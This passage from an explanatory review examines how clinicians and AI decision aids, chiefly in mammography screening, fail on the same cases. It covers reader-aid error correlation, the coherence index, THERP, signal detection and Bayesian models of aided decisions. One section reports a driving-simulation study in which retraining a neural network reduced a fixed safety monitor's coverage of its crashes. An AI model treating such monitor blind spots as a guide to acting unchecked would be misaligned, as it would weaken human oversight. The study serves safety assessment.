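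### Mistakes that software learns from clinicians

Some errors may coincide because the software learned them from clinicians. Developers train mammography models on images with labels such as "cancer" and "normal". If radiologists missed a cancer and nobody had diagnosed it by the time the developer collected the data, the image is labeled "normal", and the model learns to give similar images a low cancer score.

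Using biopsy results as labels only partly solves this problem, because doctors take biopsies only where somebody suspects cancer. Jiang and colleagues adapted their models to Australian images with 856 biopsy-proven cancers, at least 729 of which screening had found. Such training data contain few examples of cancers that screening never finds. The software that Sossavi and colleagues tested was trained to outline suspicious areas according to BI-RADS, the system radiologists use to grade suspicion, so its training target was a clinical judgement.

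Neither study measured how much overlap this causes. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on radiologists' decisions and another on outcomes from long follow-up, then compare how often each copy errs on the same cases as the same group of readers.

Amoei and colleagues argue that a language model trained on medical text may absorb the rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. Zöller and colleagues cite work in which language models reproduced race-based medicine, which treats race as a biological explanation for differences between patients. This is some evidence that models repeat bad medical ideas, but it does not show that a model and a physician make errors on the same patients.

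Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with physicians, and that the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. This suggests that models don't mainly copy physicians' habits, since they would then often give the same wrong diagnosis as physicians. Amoei and colleagues point out that similar-looking errors can have different causes. For example, a physician may fixate on a first impression, while a model may give too much weight to whatever comes first in its prompt. The evidence so far suggests that medical text causes less overlap than case difficulty does, but no study has separated the two effects.

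### Cancers missing from the reference standard

The errors that matter most for joint failure are also the easiest to leave out of a study. A cancer that both the reader and the aid miss enters the data only if somebody finds it later. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and a reader and an aid each miss 25, including 12 that both miss. If follow-up reveals half of those 12, the study counts only 6 of the shared misses.

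| Cancers in the study | Number | Reader misses | Aid misses | Both miss | Correlation (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 100 | 25 (25%) | 25 (25%) | 12 (12%) | 0.31 |
| Those found by either party or in follow-up | 94 | 19 (20%) | 19 (20%) | 6 (6%) | 0.14 |
| Those found by either party | 88 | 13 (15%) | 13 (15%) | 0 | −0.17 |

Without follow-up, the measured joint failure rate is zero by definition. The reader and the aid each look more accurate than they are, and they appear to complement each other even though they fail together almost twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

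Of six studies of AI accuracy that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, two counted only cancers found at screening. By that standard, the AI in the Spanish study would have missed no cancers, because all 13 of its misses were interval cancers. Kelly and colleagues report that their AI's sensitivity is 91% when they count only cancers found at the original screen and 54% when they include those found later.

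Longer follow-up reduces this error but adds cancers that grew after the screen, which makes the overlap look too large. The best available compromise is to follow women for years, then have radiologists review the old images and check where the software placed its marks. This still leaves out cancers that are never diagnosed, and it relies on radiologists to decide what was visible.

### How retraining can change the overlap

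A measured overlap applies only to one version of the software at one cut-off, and both can change. When Kelly and colleagues tried their AI at London screening sites in 2023, a cut-off based on older data made it flag 11% to 12% of women, while the first radiologist recalled about 4% to 5%. They changed the cut-off so that the AI flagged fewer women. Such a change can alter how many of the radiologists' misses the AI catches.

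In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a driving simulation to show that retraining can have a less obvious effect. A neural network drove the car, and a separate automated safety monitor could apply the brakes. The monitor used laser measurements of nearby objects, involved no machine learning and stayed the same throughout.

The researchers saved the driving network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 simulated scenarios with different routes and amounts of traffic. They let the car drive without the monitor. Whenever it crashed, they replayed the same trip and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds. The monitor's coverage was the share of crashes it prevented.

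Without the monitor, the network's crashes fell from an average of 0.60 per kilometre in the second version to 0.42 in the fifth. But a larger share of the remaining crashes were of kinds that the monitor could not prevent. Its coverage fell from 76% to 57% in the lightest traffic, and also fell in heavier traffic. With the monitor on, average crashes rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. If coverage had stayed the same, they would have fallen to 0.107.

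Terrosi and colleagues call such results "nasty surprises" but do not say how common they are in real systems. Their simulated car was still very unsafe, and they did not allow the monitor's false alarms to cause accidents. The experiment shows only that testing two components separately cannot rule out the problem.

The same could happen in mammography. Suppose a reader misses 20 of 80 cancers, and an aid also misses 20, 5 of which the reader also misses. An update reduces the aid's misses to 16, but the reader also misses 10 of these. The aid's sensitivity has risen from 75% to 80%, yet it now marks only 10 of the 20 cancers the reader misses, down from 15. This can happen only if the update makes the aid miss some cancers it previously marked, so a developer who reports only overall sensitivity could unintentionally hide the problem.

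Retraining can also reduce overlap. After Jiang and colleagues adapted their better model to Australian images, it failed on 32 of the 188 cancers that radiologists had previously missed, down from 59.

The monitor in the simulation applied the same rules however well the network drove, but a clinician who learns that the software has improved may check its output less carefully.

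## Modelling a clinician who sees the machine's output

In the second model that Strigini and colleagues built, which they called "sequential" operation, the aid processes the mammogram first, and the reader then decides with both the images and the aid's output in view. The model does not split the reader's work into detection and classification, and it assumes nothing about how the output affects the reader. It only separates the cases on which the aid succeeds from those on which it fails:

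P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | aid succeeds) × P(aid succeeds) + P(reader fails | aid fails) × P(aid fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". Strigini and colleagues apply the model to false negatives, so every case is a woman with cancer and every failure is a miss. The same equations with different numbers would describe false positives.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed a British trial in which 50 experienced readers judged 180 cases twice, once with a detection aid and once without. Sixty of the cases were cancers, and the aid put a prompt in the right place on 45 of them. With the aid, readers missed on average 12.4% of those 45 cancers and 59.4% of the other 15. The overall miss rate was therefore 24.2%, which is three quarters of 12.4% plus one quarter of 59.4%.

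### Easy and difficult cases

An analyst cannot use the trial's overall figures to predict what would happen in a clinic with different patients, because the model needs separate figures for different kinds of case. In principle every mammogram has its own failure probabilities, but no two mammograms are alike, so nobody could estimate them all. The analyst has to group cases that are about equally difficult for the reader and about equally difficult for the aid.

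For a class of cases x, let p(x) be its share of the case mix and m(x) the aid's failure rate. Let s(x) be the reader's failure rate when the aid succeeds, and f(x) the reader's failure rate when the aid fails. Then

P(reader fails) = sum over all classes of p(x) × [s(x) × (1 − m(x)) + f(x) × m(x)]

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of cancer. The numbers do not describe any real product, but they are realistic in size.

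| Cancers | Share in trial | Share in field | Aid fails, m(x) | Reader fails when aid fails, f(x) | Reader fails when aid succeeds, s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

On difficult cancers, the reader fails 40% of the time when the aid succeeds and 90% of the time when it fails. The aid succeeds on 59% of these cancers, so the reader's overall failure rate is 60.5%. For easy cancers, the overall rate is 14.3%.

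Weighting the two miss rates by the trial's case mix gives an overall miss rate of 23.5%, and weighting them by the field's gives 18.9%. The field rate is lower because a smaller share of the cancers there are difficult, not because the reader or the aid is any better.

Suppose the designers can cut the aid's misses tenfold on either easy cancers or difficult ones, but not both. The last row of the next table adds an aid that never fails.

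| Aid | Easy cancers missed | Difficult cancers missed | All, trial mix | All, field mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 14.3% | 60.5% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 14.0% | 60.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| Improved on difficult cancers | 14.3% | 42.1% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Perfect | 14.0% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 16.6% |

More women would be recalled if the aid improved on difficult cancers than if it improved on easy ones, even though easy cancers make up nine tenths of the field's cases. Per 1,000 cancers, improving the aid on easy cancers would remove about 57 of its misses, but only about two more women would be recalled, because the reader finds most easy cancers whether or not the aid marks them. Improving it on difficult cancers would remove 37 misses, and about 18 more women would be recalled.

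Testing the aid on its own would reverse the ranking of the two improvements, because the first raises its sensitivity in the field from 89.6% to 95.3% and the second only to 93.3%. A hospital that chose between the two versions by their sensitivity would pick the first, which helps about an eighth as much as the second.

### The coherence index

What makes the difference is how far the reader's success depends on the aid's. Strigini and colleagues measure this with

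t(x) = f(x) − s(x)

which is the reader's failure rate when the aid fails minus the rate when it succeeds. In the example, t is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.5 for difficult ones. Substituting s(x) + t(x) for f(x) in the equation simplifies it to

P(reader fails) = sum over all classes of p(x) × [s(x) + m(x) × t(x)]

If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the aid is right. If t(x) is 0, the reader is equally likely to be right whether the aid is right or wrong, for instance because the reader has come to distrust the aid and ignores it.

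The index t(x) compares readers who receive right output with readers who receive wrong output. Neither group is working unaided, so Strigini and colleagues warn against reading t(x) as the benefit of having the aid. The prompts may still distract a reader who ignores them, and that reader may do worse than without the aid. In the British trial, t was 0.47 for cancers as a whole, yet readers missed 24.2% of cancers with the aid and 24.7% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

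### The floor on improvement

In the simplified equation, for a single class of cases, the reader's failure rate falls linearly with the aid's failure rate m(x), with slope t(x). When m(x) reaches zero, the reader still fails at the rate s(x). Improving the aid cannot bring the reader's failure rate below s(x) unless readers also change how they respond to correct output.

In the example, the floor is 14% for easy cancers and 40% for difficult ones, or 16.6% for the field's case mix. The pair currently misses 189 of every 1,000 cancers, and a perfect aid would prevent only 23 of these misses. Preventing the rest would require better readers or a better way of showing them the output.

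Estimates of a tool's potential often leave out this floor. Without the aid, the British readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 wrong, including 314 about cancers that the aid marks correctly. If they had recalled every correctly marked cancer, as well as all those they found unaided, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. This calculation sets s(x) to zero, but readers with the aid still made 279 wrong decisions about correctly marked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that the potential improvement was not realistic, at least in that setting.

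The floor on clinicians' error rate can be higher when the task is harder. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that accepts sound as input. The model proposes one of seven categories, such as benign lesions or spasmodic dysphonia, from recordings of a hoarse patient's voice, some patient information and acoustic measurements. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat clinicians first categorised 25 patients each without the AI. One to two weeks later, they reviewed their answers with a card showing the AI's category and its reasons. When the AI was right, the clinicians' final answer was still wrong 30% of the time. If they responded in the same way to an AI that was always right, roughly 30% of their answers would be wrong.

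That estimate is probably too low, because it pools easy and difficult patients. The patients an AI gets right are more often easy, so clinicians do better on them than on the whole mix. In the mammography example, pooling would put the floor for the field at 15.7% instead of the correct 16.6%.

### Where the aid's failures fall

Analysts may be tempted to use three averages: the reader's failure rate when the aid succeeds, the aid's failure rate, and t. Strigini and colleagues show that these are not enough, because averaging over the case mix again leaves a covariance:

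P(reader fails) = average s(x) + average m(x) × average t(x) + covariance of m(x) and t(x)

In the field example, s averages 16.6%. The aid fails on 10.4% of cancers and t averages 0.086, so their product adds 0.9 percentage points, giving 17.5%. The correct figure is 18.9%, and the remaining 1.4 points are the covariance. The covariance is positive because the aid fails most often on difficult cancers, where its failure also affects the reader most.

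The covariance in this model is between the aid's difficulties and the reader's dependence on the aid, rather than between the aid's difficulties and the reader's, as in the parallel detection model. A developer can reduce it without making the aid more accurate on average, by accepting more misses on cancers that readers find anyway in exchange for fewer where t is high. Alberdi and colleagues, in their later handbook chapter, consider such tuning feasible because designers can choose how to trade missed cancers against false prompts, and a tool that combines several algorithms may allow a different choice for each kind of case. They add that this might reduce false prompts overall, since the aid would not need to be equally sensitive for every kind of case.

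### Carrying trial results into a clinic

To predict results in a clinic, an analyst keeps the failure rates that the trial measured for each class of case and replaces the trial's case mix with the clinic's. This requires classes that can be recognised in both the trial and the clinic. "Difficult" is a poor label if it means that many readers in the trial missed the cancer, because a clinic cannot count how many of its own cancers are difficult in that sense before it buys the aid. Alberdi and colleagues wanted classes based on characteristics that a clinic could estimate in advance and that predict the aid's effect well, but said that further studies would have to find them.

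Readers differ too. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) used the British data to estimate the aid's effect for different combinations of reader and cancer. With the aid, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the other six found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The dividing lines between these groups were derived from the same data, so the exact figures need confirmation in another group of readers. But if effects differ in direction like this, an average close to zero in one trial is a poor guide to the aid's effect in a clinic with other readers and other cancers. The analyst would need to weight combinations of reader and case, not only kinds of case.

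Using more classes also leaves less data for each. Strigini and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the trial had measured every rate precisely. With 60 cancers split as in their example, 48 would be easy and 12 difficult, and the aid would fail on about three of the easy ones and five of the difficult ones. Every estimate of how readers behave when the aid fails would then depend on a few mammograms. Recruiting more readers would not solve this, because they would all see the same few failures.

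### Shared difficulty that looks like influence

Shared difficulty can make t(x) high even when readers do not follow the aid. Take the earlier example, in which readers and the aid each overlook 5% of easy cancers and 60% of hard ones, and suppose that the readers never see the aid's output. They overlook 36% of the cancers it overlooks and 7% of those it detects. If an analyst treats all these cancers as one class, t is 0.29.

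Acting on that figure would be a mistake. The model would predict that cutting the aid's misses tenfold would reduce the readers' misses from 10.5% to 7.8%, when in reality their misses would stay at 10.5%. Strigini and colleagues at first call t(x) an "importance index", but for this reason they conclude that "coherence index" is the better name. It measures how closely the reader's successes and failures match the aid's, whatever the cause.

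Sorting cases more finely reduces the problem but does not remove it. A better check is to have readers judge the same cases without the aid, because any gap that appears then cannot be due to seeing its output. The table shows this check applied to the British mammography trial and the study by Hou and colleagues.

| Readers' failure rate | Aid right | Aid wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, without aid | 14.0% | 57.1% | 43.1 points |
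| Mammography, with aid | 12.4% | 59.4% | 47.0 points |
| Voice disorders, without AI | 44.8% | 61.4% | 16.6 points |
| Voice disorders, with AI | 30.0% | 70.1% | 40.1 points |

In mammography, the gap was almost as large when readers could not see the prompts (only about 4 points smaller), so most of the index of 0.47 reflects shared difficulty. The aid could still have had more than a little influence on individual decisions, because harm to some readers can offset help to others in an average.

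In the voice study, the gap grew from 17 to 40 points after clinicians saw the AI's answer. Some of the increase may have come from reconsidering the cases rather than from the AI. The clinicians always worked without the AI first, so the second round also gave them a second look at each patient, and a second look may help more with easy patients. A group that reconsidered without seeing the AI's answer would have shown how much of the increase came from the second look.

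The two tools also gave different output. The mammography prompts only marked places to examine, while the card named a category that a clinician could simply adopt.

### When readers' behaviour changes

The model's predictions assume that s(x) and f(x) stay as they were in the trial. Strigini and colleagues expected this to hold for small changes but not necessarily for large ones, because the conditions of use also affect how people behave.

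Prevalence, for example, does not appear in the equation for missed cancers, which concerns only women who have cancer and weights them by the kind of cancer. But it can alter the reader's failure rates. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancers and 50 normal cases to an urban hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where cancers were common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during ordinary work. *The message matters* describes many laboratory experiments in which people also missed a target more often when it was rare.

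This could undo the correction for case mix. In the example, moving from the trial to the field reduced missed cancers from 23.5% to 18.9%. If the rarity of cancer in the field also raises each of the reader's failure rates by a quarter, capped at 100%, the field figure becomes 23.1%, almost the same as in the trial. Prevalence may also change how strongly readers respond to the aid, which is partly why Alberdi and colleagues describe any estimate obtained by reweighting trial results as "preliminary".

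Reading conditions in the clinic also differ from those in the British trial. Participants in the trial were asked to decide as if they were the only reader, but Alberdi and colleagues note that readers in the national programme usually work in pairs and often settle cases by discussion. Readers in the clinic can also consult earlier mammograms and medical records, which may affect how they interpret a prompt, and they use the tool long enough to form a view of when to trust it.

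Improving the aid can change how readers treat it. *Automated decision aids* reports an experiment in which people trusted aids set to 95% reliability more than aids set to 75%, and the more reliable aids affected their choices more. If the same is true of clinicians, a more accurate aid will have a higher t(x), and its remaining errors will do more harm. Amoei and colleagues include this in what they call "complementarity drift", in which a model gets better on average but complements clinicians less well. This can happen because the model's errors move to cases that clinicians also get wrong, which changes m(x), or because clinicians learn to defer, which changes t(x).

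Strigini and colleagues thought that readers in screening might not notice a change in how often the aid misses cancers. If 80 women in 10,000 have cancer, the aid as tested in the field example misses about eight of them, and the version improved on difficult cancers misses about five. To detect that difference, a reader would need to go through thousands of mammograms and find out which unmarked ones were cancers. The argument is weaker for false prompts, because readers see them every day, and it does not apply if the manufacturer tells readers that the new version is better.

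### Predicting the effect of an updated aid

Chen and Oberst (2025) directly address the problem of changing trust in *Just Trial Once*. They consider a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to different models, or to none, and ask what can be learned from it about a new model that was not included.

For each kind of patient, the method uses the trial models that gave the same output as the new model would. If one of them was less accurate overall than the new model, its patients' outcomes set a lower limit on how well patients would do with the new model; if it was more accurate, they set an upper limit. Where no trial model gave that output for such patients, the method allows for any outcome from the worst possible to the best. The result is therefore a range, which is narrow only if the trial covered most of the outputs the new model would give.

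The limits depend on the assumption that when two models give the same output for a patient, the patient does no worse if the output comes from the more accurate model. This is plausible for a correct alert, because clinicians are more likely to act on it if they trust the model more. It is doubtful for a wrong alert, because that trust also makes them more likely to follow the model's mistakes. Chen and Oberst propose checking the assumption by comparing patients for whom two trial models gave the same output. But this compares averages, so if most of those outputs were correct, the benefit to some patients could hide harm to others.

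The method also assumes that clinicians who receive no alert act as they would without the model. This fits poorly with mammography, where readers may take the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The method works without this assumption, but it then uses less data and gives a wider range.

Chen and Oberst's simulation supports the same conclusion as the example with easy and difficult cancers. One simulated model alerts clinicians to the patients most likely to develop a disease, whom they are already watching, and another alerts them to patients they would otherwise neglect. The simulation's probabilities imply that the first model is correct for 62.5% of patients and the second for 47.5%, but survival is 48% with the first and 71% with the second. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial, with different outputs for different kinds of patients, so that researchers can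 learn more from it about later versions.

### Could field trials replace the model?

Strigini and colleagues argue that trials under realistic conditions may be infeasible, whereas a model lets an analyst use whatever is already known about how people respond to different machines and cases. They were answering an objection they anticipated, that only such a trial can establish whether an aid helps if readers' behaviour may change whenever anything else does.

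In this example, a field trial to confirm that improving the aid on difficult cancers reduces misses from 18.9% to 17.1% would need about 6,800 women with cancer in each group, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, researchers would have to screen about 850,000 women per group and then follow them long enough to discover the cancers that readers missed.

Screening programmes have since shown that very large field studies of AI are possible. But each study tests particular software in a particular programme, and developers may replace the software before the follow-up is complete. Somebody still has to judge whether the results apply to the new version.

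An analyst can use the model to help with that judgement without knowing exactly how readers will react, by trying a range of values and seeing when the decision would change. In the example, readers might trust the improved aid more, and so fail more often on the easy cancers it still misses. Their failure rate on those cancers would have to rise from 18% to about 47% before the improvement on difficult cancers stopped being worthwhile.

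## Ways of representing operator behaviour

The sequential model uses the reader's failure rates when the aid is right and when it is wrong, but it does not explain them. An analyst who has no trial data, or who expects readers to behave differently in the clinic than in trials, needs a model of how people use an aid's output. Engineers, psychologists and economists have developed several, but most were not designed to account for cases that are hard for both the reader and the aid.

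### Dependence levels from the nuclear industry

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people's mistakes will contribute to an accident. One of its most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The analyst breaks a job in a power plant into small tasks and gives each a basic error probability, k, which applies when the task stands alone. If the previous task has failed, the analyst raises this probability according to how dependent the two tasks are:

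P(second task fails | first task failed) = k + a × (1 − k)

The degree of dependence, a, can take only five values. With a basic error probability of 0.1 for both tasks, they give these results:

| Level of dependence | a | Second task fails if the first failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
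| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement. A 1980 draft of the handbook recommends a higher level for tasks that are close together in time or space and for people with similar training and status. Its example is someone checking the arithmetic on a tax return. Adding up a column again in the same direction has high dependence on the first attempt, and adding it in the opposite direction has low dependence. Redoing the sums a day later has zero dependence. Errors of interpretation still have high or complete dependence after a day, because a person who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again.

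The handbook calls these numbers "interim values", and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, say that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades without a documented technical basis. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 100% across the eight pairs of actions they list. Each estimate comes from only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, which is too little data to replace the old values, but the results give little support to using one level for many different pairs.

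To apply THERP to mammography, an analyst would treat the aid's output as the first task and the reader's decision as the second. If the two have equal failure rates, the dependence parameter a equals the correlation coefficient φ. The correlation of about 0.3 between one physician's errors and one language model's would then fall in the wide gap between moderate and high dependence.

A more serious problem is that the levels mainly describe how one task affects the next. In the British trial of a detection aid, readers who could not see the prompts could not be influenced by them, so an analyst might well choose zero dependence. The readers would then miss 24.7% of the cancers that the aid missed, the same as their overall rate. They actually missed 57.1%, which corresponds to a = 43%, and seeing the prompts raised a only to 46%. The handbook's tax example similarly allows zero dependence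 between a taxpayer and a firm that prepare the same return separately, even for errors of interpretation, although an ambiguous instruction could mislead both.

Estimating a from data would not fix this, because the estimate depends on the case mix. In the earlier example, the reader and the aid each miss 5% of easy cancers and 60% of hard ones. If one cancer in ten is hard, a is 0.29. With the same reader and aid, a would be 0.20 if one in twenty were hard and 0.36 if one in five were.

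THERP also has equations for what happens after the first task succeeds. Combining them with those for failure gives

reader's failure rate with the aid = (1 − a) × reader's own rate + a × aid's rate

This is a weighted average of the two parties' failure rates, so an aid that fails more often than the reader could only do harm. But such an aid can help if it marks the cancers that the reader overlooks. A single level of dependence cannot represent this, which makes THERP a poor fit for an aid that fails on particular cases. It is better suited to its original purpose of stopping analysts from multiplying small error probabilities into implausibly low ones. According to the handbook, analysts should be suspicious of a very low joint error probability when one person is checking another.

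The NRC's newer guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, has analysts work out how the first failure changes the context for the second. This describes influence better, since a missing prompt does change the context in which a reader judges a shadow. However, a faint tumour can make both the AI and the reader fail without either failure affecting the other.

### Two thresholds for acting

Signal detection theory represents the operator's judgement on each case. A reader forms an impression of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and recalls the woman if the impression exceeds a threshold. Mammograms with cancer look more suspicious on average than those without, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′. A reader with a higher d′ is better at telling the groups apart, whereas moving the threshold only trades sensitivity against specificity.

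In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin extended signal detection theory to people who use an aid. In their contingent-criterion model, the operator applies a low threshold for reporting a problem when the aid signals one and a high threshold when it does not. The model takes as inputs the operator's unaided sensitivity (d′), the aid's rates of correct and false alarms, and the two thresholds. It predicts how many problems the operator and aid will detect together and how many false alarms they will raise.

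It also gives the best thresholds to use. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a 2025 experiment, gives the formula for when misses and false alarms are equally costly:

threshold = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the probability that there is a problem, given the aid's output, and zero is the midpoint between the two averages. The thresholds should be further apart when the aid is more reliable, and also when the task is harder, because a harder task has a smaller d′.

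*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested how close people come to this standard. In three experiments, a total of about 110 participants judged whether images made of random dots contained more orange or blue. On some trials, an aid gave its verdict first, and participants knew that it was right 93% of the time. The last row of the table is calculated from the first experiment's average results.

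| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | about 84% |
| Participants with the aid | about 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% |
| Participants with the aid, using the best thresholds | about 95% |

The aid helped, but participants would have done better by copying it every time. Their sensitivity (d′) with the aid was 0.65 to 0.75 below what the best thresholds would have given. They moved their thresholds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Telling them how strong the aid's evidence was on each trial made no measurable difference.

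Other experiments found similar underuse. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searching X-ray images of luggage for knives performed most like someone who defers to the aid half the time. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports that 127 participants fell furthest short of the best strategy when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when the thresholds should be furthest apart. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) found that people combined their judgements with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

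A small average shift in thresholds may mean that people adjust too little on every case, or that they ignore the aid on most cases and copy it on the rest. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues compared these explanations in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (2023) and found that a mixture of both fitted their data best. In a clinic, a reader who shifts the threshold slightly will change only borderline decisions, but one who sometimes copies the aid could dismiss an obvious cancer because the aid didn't flag it.

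A high coherence index t is not in itself evidence of careless reliance, because even ideal use of an aid makes people worse on the cases it gets wrong. A typical participant in the first dot experiment detected about 82% of signals without the aid. With the aid and the best thresholds, that person would detect about 99% of the signals that the aid reported but only 37% of those it missed. Then t would be 0.62, even though the person would be using the aid perfectly and the aid's errors were unrelated to how hard the images were.

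The calculation of the best thresholds assumes that the cases the aid misses are no harder for the operator than the cases it gets right. That was true of the dot experiments, because the computer drew the aid's evidence at random, separately from the image, but it is not true of mammography. Suppose an aid misses 5% of easy cancers and 60% of hard ones, or 10.5% overall, and leaves 80% of healthy women unmarked. On average, the absence of a prompt divides the odds of cancer by about 7.6 (0.8/0.105). But if a reader sees a faint shadow that could only be a hard cancer or harmless tissue, the absence of a prompt divides the odds by only about 1.3 (0.8/0.6). A reader who applied the average figure to that shadow would be far too reassured.

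Readers who respond only weakly to a missing prompt may therefore be using the aid sensibly, because it tends to miss faint cancers. The dot and baggage experiments cannot show how much of clinicians' apparent underuse this explains. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar simplification. It treats taking advice as a detection task, with separate probabilities of accepting correct and wrong advice, but multiplies the person's accuracy by the AI's as if their errors were independent.

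Signal detection is still useful for finding changes that overall accuracy doesn't show. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received AI recommendations were about as accurate as those using a design that helped them weigh hypotheses, but they needed less evidence to confirm a match. In screening, this shift would mean more false recalls and fewer missed cancers, which have very different consequences.

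### Two opinions about the same image

Economists use the rules of probability to define how a radiologist should respond to an AI. A radiologist who already has an opinion about an X-ray should revise it by as much as the AI's prediction adds to what they know. Researchers can compare radiologists' decisions with this standard to estimate how much weight radiologists give the AI and whether they allow for overlap between its evidence and their own.

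To represent how a radiologist uses an AI's prediction, researchers need to know what the radiologist thought before seeing it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had some radiologists assess the same patients with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. In all, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and gave the probability that various conditions were present. Some also received the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

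The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The radiologists moved their answers towards the AI's, which improved their assessments when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history did improve their performance.

Agarwal and colleagues found that a combination of two errors best explained these results. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came partly from the same image. Economists call the second error correlation neglect.

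Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output, considered by itself, would triple the odds. If it reflects something the radiologist did not know, the correct chance is now 43%. If it reflects only the same shadow, the correct chance is still 20%, and a radiologist who triples the odds has counted the shadow twice.

Suppose instead that the radiologist gives the AI half the weight it would deserve if its evidence were independent, multiplying the odds by the square root of three. The resulting probability is about 30%, which is too low if the AI's information is new and too high if it is not. Underweighting alone can only lose some of the AI's benefit, because the radiologist still moves part of the way towards the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues show that ignoring the overlap can make decisions worse than having no AI.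 In this example the two errors partly cancel when the AI adds nothing new, so training radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them about overlap could do harm.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, generalise this argument. They divide the effect of an AI into two parts:

benefit = value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge − loss from combining the two badly

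For someone who combines information perfectly, the loss is zero and the AI cannot do harm. For someone who ignores overlap, the AI can help or harm, depending on how much of its information the person already has. Even a weak AI helps when the overlap is small, but when it is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. These results are purely theoretical and concern shared information rather than shared errors, which are different because a clinician and an AI can study the same image and still fail on different cases.

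People sometimes combine AI recommendations with their own judgement well enough to benefit. Amin and colleagues cite image-classification research by Steyvers and colleagues (2022) as one example of AI recommendations improving performance. However, giving AI recommendations too little weight, known as automation neglect, seems to be common. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants held on to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

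The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not all benefit equally. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the results of all 227, turning each probability into a yes-or-no answer. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Martin then related each radiologist's improvement to their accuracy and calibration (how closely average confidence matched accuracy), both measured without AI on other patients.

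Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower improved by 0.69 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by 0.49 points more. Better calibration plausibly helps because people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to listen to the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests a related mechanism, in which overconfident people give too much weight to their own first opinion.

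The accuracy result is more secure than the calibration result, which was statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.026) but not under two other measures of calibration, or when Martin looked only at readings with clinical history. Both results are associations, so they do not show that training a radiologist to be better calibrated would increase the benefit from AI.

This research comes closest to measuring how clinicians handle overlapping evidence, but if the participants, the AI and the five experts all overlooked the same thing, the study counted them all as correct. It can therefore show how radiologists misuse information that is visible to experts, but not how often they all fail together.

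### Why "complacency" explains too little

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that operators miss things an aid also missed for several reasons. People often blame complacency, meaning that the operator trusted the machine and stopped paying attention, but they consider this only one of the causes. Their diagram, based on earlier research and their own work in mammography, shows chains of cause and effect that lead to these omissions through three kinds of behaviour.

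In reduced search, the reader does not examine the whole image. Trust in the aid can cause this, but so can the work of checking its prompts. An aid that detects more cancers usually also places more false prompts, and a reader who has to rule out each one has less time and attention for the rest of the image. The reader may then miss a cancer without having relied on the aid.

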